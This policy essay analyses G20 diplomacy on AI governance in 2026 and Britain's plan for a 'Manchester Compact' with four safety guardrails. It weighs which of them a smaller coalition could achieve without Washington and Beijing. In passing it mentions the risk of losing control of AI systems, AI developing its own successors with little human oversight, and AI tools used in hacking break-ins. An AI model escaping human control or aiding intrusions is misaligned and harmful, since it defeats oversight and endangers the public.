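AI is one subject on which the United States has obtained an agreed text this year. Technology and trade ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September. Before the meeting, a White House official told Reuters that Washington would press members not to create new organizations to oversee AI, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). Stan pointed out that the administration wanted to prevent governments from creating bodies that could write AI rules, and was not proposing any rules of its own.

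Canada had indicated it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. The heads of OpenAI and Nvidia attended in person. China's vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, called for a global system of AI governance based on broad consensus, with the UN as the main channel for setting standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026).

The ministers nevertheless reached agreement, as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) announced. Their statement covers AI, research, intellectual property, workforce development and supply chains (*G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology*, 2026). IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) says the principles aim to speed up innovation, investment and growth. The statement warns against overly strict rules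 for technologies such as AI, according to RYT9's *G20 เห็นพ้องหลักการส่งเสริมนวัตกรรม AI เตือนกฎเข้มงวดเกินไปอาจฉุดเทคโนโลยี*.

The Council for Innovation Promotion, an American intellectual property lobby group, praised the result in a letter to the two hosts (C4IP, 2026). It welcomed the "Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies" for recognizing that policymakers should weigh the costs of delaying innovation as well as the risks of pursuing it. A government could follow that advice and still create an AI regulator. The EU could therefore accept the text without changing its AI Act, just as it could sign India's AI declaration in February.

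The administration has not settled the same questions at home. Curi (2026) reports in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* that in September it was still debating whether to support an American oversight body for AI modeled on FINRA, the organization through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. If the United States creates its own regulator, it may find it harder to object to other countries' regulators, though it could still object to an international one.

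The Chapel Hill text is also narrower in tone than what the G20 agreed in 2019, during Trump's first presidency. That year all the members, including China, endorsed non-binding principles under which AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe" throughout their life. Later summits reaffirmed these principles, but they include no way to check whether anyone follows them.

### Atlanta and the draft for Miami

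The G20 foreign ministers met in Atlanta on 30 and 31 October and ended without a joint communiqué. *G20 foreign ministers to end Atlanta meeting without consensus on key issues* (Lee, 2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the hosts had long planned a chair's statement because of disputes over Ukraine, the war with Iran, American tariffs and the South China Sea. Some members also objected to South Africa's exclusion. Secretary of State Marco Rubio cancelled the group photograph after European ministers threatened to boycott it because Russia's foreign minister would be in it.

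Bishnu J (2026), in *G20 foreign ministers end Atlanta talks without consensus on key global issues*, confirmed that the meeting produced a chair's statement. Rubio told reporters afterwards that the participants recognized the importance of subjects such as free shipping and critical minerals but disagreed on solutions, according to 王 (2026), in *G20-Außenministertreffen endet ohne gemeinsames Kommuniqué*. The United States, which had told South Africa in 2025 that it could properly issue only a chair's statement, issued one itself in 2026 because the participants disagreed.

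The leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a collection of leaders' and experts' views, lists the themes as growth, affordable energy and technology, with support for "super intelligence" under technology. On 4 December the Russian diplomat Marat Berdyev told the Russian newspaper Izvestia that the draft declaration was at an advanced stage but that members still disagreed on some sections, particularly trade (Вести.ru's *Посол Бердыев заявил о разногласиях по итоговой декларации саммита G20*). Izvestia's *Заключить контакт* (2026) says the United States is demanding an update to world trade rules that would legitimize Trump's tariffs.

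The trade dispute could decide whether AI appears in an agreed text, even though the dispute doesn't concern AI. If the leaders settle their differences, they may repeat some of the Chapel Hill language, which the ministers prepared partly for this summit. Britain would then inherit a leaders' text that emphasizes the cost of regulation, and any member could cite that text against something stricter. If the declaration fails and Trump issues his own statement, Britain will have more freedom over wording but less reason to expect agreement on anything.

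### What Britain wants in 2027

Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who took office in July, plans to make AI the main subject of Britain's G20 year and to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that countries must "draw a line in the sand" so that humans always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) lists four "guardrails" on which he wants international agreement:

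- AI does what people want, and people can notice when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public are informed.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, serving science and medicine and kept away from people who would misuse it.

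These aims are not yet binding. The AI Security Institute is supposed to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the Miami summit. The plan's value depends heavily on how specific those standards are. A standard could define which incidents a company must report and within how many days, or it could only recommend transparency "as appropriate".

Britain's latest budget backs the plan with another £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services, and Burnham offered other governments the institute's expertise. This gives the compact a better start than most summit texts, because much of what survived from Bletchley depended on British funding.

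The government's legal position at home is weaker. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight. Waiting spares British companies rules that their competitors don't face, but it also means Burnham will be asking other governments to accept duties that Britain has not imposed on its own developers. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British law on incident reports and outside testing would cover at least one leading laboratory without anyone else's consent. It would also show other governments that Britain was prepared to bear some of the burden itself, as the United States did when it outlawed money laundering before asking others to.

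### Where Washington and Beijing stand

In September, Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker" with good relations in Washington, Beijing and Brussels (Stanciuc, 2026, in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He said he did not want to be a "doom-monger" and would assure Trump that Britain favoured a measured approach. Trump has acknowledged some risks from AI but called warnings that it threatens human survival a "HOAX".

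The administration can work with Britain on AI security without agreeing to global rules. Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, reported that Burnham's first speech to the UN came with a British–American partnership on AI in defence, alongside a push for global rules that Trump rejects. Britain may therefore get further by describing a proposal as security cooperation between governments than by calling it governance, even if officials would do much the same work under either name. Such issue-framing would be useful as long as the proposal kept its testing and reporting.

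China has supported international governance of AI much more warmly, but it wants the UN at the centre. A compact written by rich countries could look to Beijing like the club it warned against when the UN launched its AI dialogue. China also has substantial objections to inspection. In March 2026 the British foreign policy institute Chatham House published *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), which argued that China cannot accept outsiders having access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or to training processes. The paper also argued that the United States had no incentive to restrain its industry through an international agreement when it could regulate at home.

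### Which guardrails could do without them?

A chair's text, a small group and a deal that includes both AI powers could each do something different for the four guardrails.

| Guardrail | As a chair's text | As a small-group agreement | What needs the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | A statement of principle | Rules for AI used in members' own markets | Limits on how companies develop the most capable models |
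| Openness and incident reports | A common reporting form | Reports as a condition of doing business | Full reporting on models that companies use only internally |
| Independent checks | A call for outside testing | Joint testing by national institutes | Reliable access before release, and inspection of training |
| Public benefit and misuse | Support for AI in science and medicine | Shared safeguards and threat warnings | Rules on releasing dangerous models, and protection against theft |

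Human control is the easiest guardrail for governments to endorse, but it is also the hardest to carry out. Hardly any government would publicly argue that people should lose control of AI, and the 2019 principles already refer to safeguards for human decisions. Burnham could include a sentence endorsing human control in his own summary or a leaders' declaration, but nobody can yet guarantee that control. In a letter of 29 November, the AI Security Institute told him there were "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

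The institute worries most about AI that develops its own successors with little human involvement. That work takes place inside the leading laboratories, before a product reaches any foreign market. A small group could require hospitals and power companies to keep a way to switch off their AI systems, which is worthwhile but doesn't address the main concern. A limit on automated AI research would need both Washington and Beijing, as well as a way to detect violations. Detection may be harder than for a limit on chips because the research can look like ordinary computer use.

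A small group could do much more about openness. Even a chair's text recommending a common reporting form could help. The EU already requires companies that sell the most capable models there to report serious incidents. If Britain, Canada, Japan and others adopted compatible rules, companies would have a reason to prepare one set of reports for all of them, whatever the US government thought of the compact. Members could then share the reports, which would go further than anything the Bletchley texts clearly achieved.

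The gap is in what happens before a model is released. A foreign government has an obvious claim to know about an accident that affects its citizens, but a weaker claim to information about a model that a company in California or Hangzhou uses only for its own research. The developer's home government is best placed to demand that information. Companies might also disclose less to everyone if members of the group treated each report as evidence for a fine, so the standards would need to give prompt reporting some protection.

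Independent checks fall somewhere in between. Britain's institute already tests American models with the companies' consent, and a group of institutes could divide the work, repeat one another's tests and publish common methods. Because these institutes already exist, the arrangement would avoid Washington's main stated objection, which is to creating a new oversight body.

Beijing might also accept some testing despite its objection, because testers can question a finished model through a controlled connection without seeing its weights or how the company trained it. But they could miss dangers that only the training records would reveal. American companies' consent is less secure, because a government that could make Anthropic suspend two models in June can probably also discourage a company from giving foreigners early access. Joint testing can begin without an American signature, but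 it is unlikely to last if the United States actively opposes it.

The fourth guardrail aims both to promote AI for science and medicine and to keep AI away from criminals and terrorists. Almost any government would support the first aim, so Britain could easily collect many signatures for a compact that mainly promised it. Such a compact would resemble India's February declaration. The second aim is the one that affects safety, and the two powers have some shared interest in it because criminals and terrorists threaten them both.

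China may be the harder partner here. Jiang said in Chapel Hill that openness was inherent in AI's development and the way to close the gap between rich and poor countries. A rule against releasing dangerous models without safeguards would affect China's strongest companies and the many poorer countries that use their products. A small group could improve security at its own laboratories and share warnings about misuse, but it could not keep a capable model from criminals if a company outside the group had published the weights, because nobody can recall them.

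### A coalition of the willing

Burnham has reason to plan for a smaller agreement from the start. ENIKOS's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying an analysis by Politico, describes the British plan as a "coalition of the willing" that would unite rich countries around common standards. In this account, Britain's first task at the G20 is to win agreement on technical standards for developing advanced AI. The obstacles include American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements inside the British government and very little time.

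Britain could work with several groups of countries. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) encourages Britain to advance cooperation among middle powers, which increasingly see the need for it. Rogers (2026), in *Britain's chairing of the G20 should start with the Commonwealth*, recommends starting with the Commonwealth and warns that Britain may have to save the G20, and consensus-based cooperation, in 2027. Australia, Canada, India and South Africa also belong to both the G20 and the Commonwealth. They would give the project a broader base than a group of rich countries would, but they disagree about a good deal. For example, India wrote the softest of the AI summit texts, and South Africa did not sign it.

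A coalition limited to countries without the leading laboratories would cover very little of the risk. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against losing control of AI but needs the United States and China to join. That is clearly right for the human-control guardrail. The case for starting with fewer countries is stronger for reporting and testing, where the members have large markets and their own experts.

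If Britain first seeks one text for all 21 members, each will have a chance to weaken the standards before anyone has tried them. If a smaller group first agrees on a reporting form and a testing programme, Britain can present the G20 with something that already works and ask leaders only to welcome it. The text could then record a dissent from Washington, as in Hamburg, without stopping the programme. But China and others may dislike being asked to welcome rules they had no part in writing, as several countries did when they first saw the Copenhagen Accord.

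South Korea, which hosts the G20 in 2028, co-hosted the Seoul AI summit with Britain and was one of the governments that planned joint testing at Bletchley. The compact could therefore have two sympathetic hosts in a row, which few recent G20 initiatives have had. Britain could use this by asking for a first progress report in 2028, though requiring one sooner would be sensible because AI changes so quickly.

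### Does a crisis have to come first?

In their March study, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues doubted that any of this diplomacy would be enough, arguing that better-designed summits and clearer principles cannot overcome the differences between the main players. They wrote that rapid progress "may only" become possible once governments and companies can no longer ignore the consequences of doing nothing. A financial collapse, a disaster involving autonomous weapons or the loss of control over an AI system could shorten the time for decisions and weaken vetoes. They did not wish for such a crisis and accepted that limited cooperation was possible in narrow areas without one.

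The G20's history supports them. Its leaders began meeting in November 2008, during the financial crisis. At their London summit the following April, hosted by Gordon Brown, they created the Financial Stability Board out of a weaker forum. The board's charter creates no legal obligations, but it has a secretariat and is still working 17 years later. Its chair told G20 finance ministers around the start of September that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. Burnham hopes to follow Brown's example, according to ENIKOS, but Brown had a banking collapse to help him persuade the other leaders.

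Other cases fit less well. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a cautionary tale. Even after the attacks of September 2001, few countries passed strong laws against financing terrorism until foreign banks began to react to a public list. Basel III, which the study cites as an achievement of the financial crisis, is weakening as memories of the crisis fade. Governments reached the Paris Agreement and the global minimum tax without a comparable emergency. A crisis seems to help governments agree, but pressure and institutions better explain whether they keep their agreements.

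Autumn 2026 was a partial test. In August, Washington settled its voluntary hacking tests days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed the break-ins by their AI tools. But G20 ministers meeting a few weeks later agreed on a text that warned against excessive regulation. In Britain, a cyberattack disabled online services at the Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, although the investigation was continuing. In early December, four large AI companies jointly called for new security standards in cryptography, according to a headline carried by ENIKOS.

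These events changed national policy. Burnham has admitted that he first needed persuading to give AI its own cabinet minister, and that he was astonished by how much more serious the subject had become in his four months in office. By the end of November he had made AI his priority for the G20. But so far neither Washington nor Beijing has accepted any international duty that it rejected before the summer, which fits the argument that only a larger shock would change their positions.

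We would also expect this if even large shocks mostly produce national responses. The argument is hard to disprove, because its supporters can say after each failure that the crisis was too small. A fair test would be whether, in 2027, the United States and China accept a shared duty to report serious AI incidents without a disaster worse than this autumn's. If they do, a crisis was not necessary even for the two participants hardest to persuade.

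Atlanta shows that a crisis is not always enough to produce agreement. The foreign ministers met during two wars that had pushed up fuel prices around the world, and still could not agree. "We have participants in those wars around the table," Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, told reporters. In 2008, by contrast, the leaders faced a shared loss and had good reason to stop it together. An AI disaster with no obvious culprit might resemble 2008, but an attack that one government blamed on another would be much more like Atlanta.

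Wilkinson and colleagues recommended preparing now, with ready-to-use treaty texts, formal emergency powers for national AI institutes, shutdown protocols for models and private channels between rival governments. Much of this would be useful even if their prediction is wrong. Britain could use these ideas to add to its proposal, because none of the four guardrails covers how governments would act together in an emergency. An agreed list of contacts and a rule for calling an urgent meeting would require no new regulator or access to model weights, so they may be among the few measures that Washington and Beijing could both accept before anything goes badly wrong.
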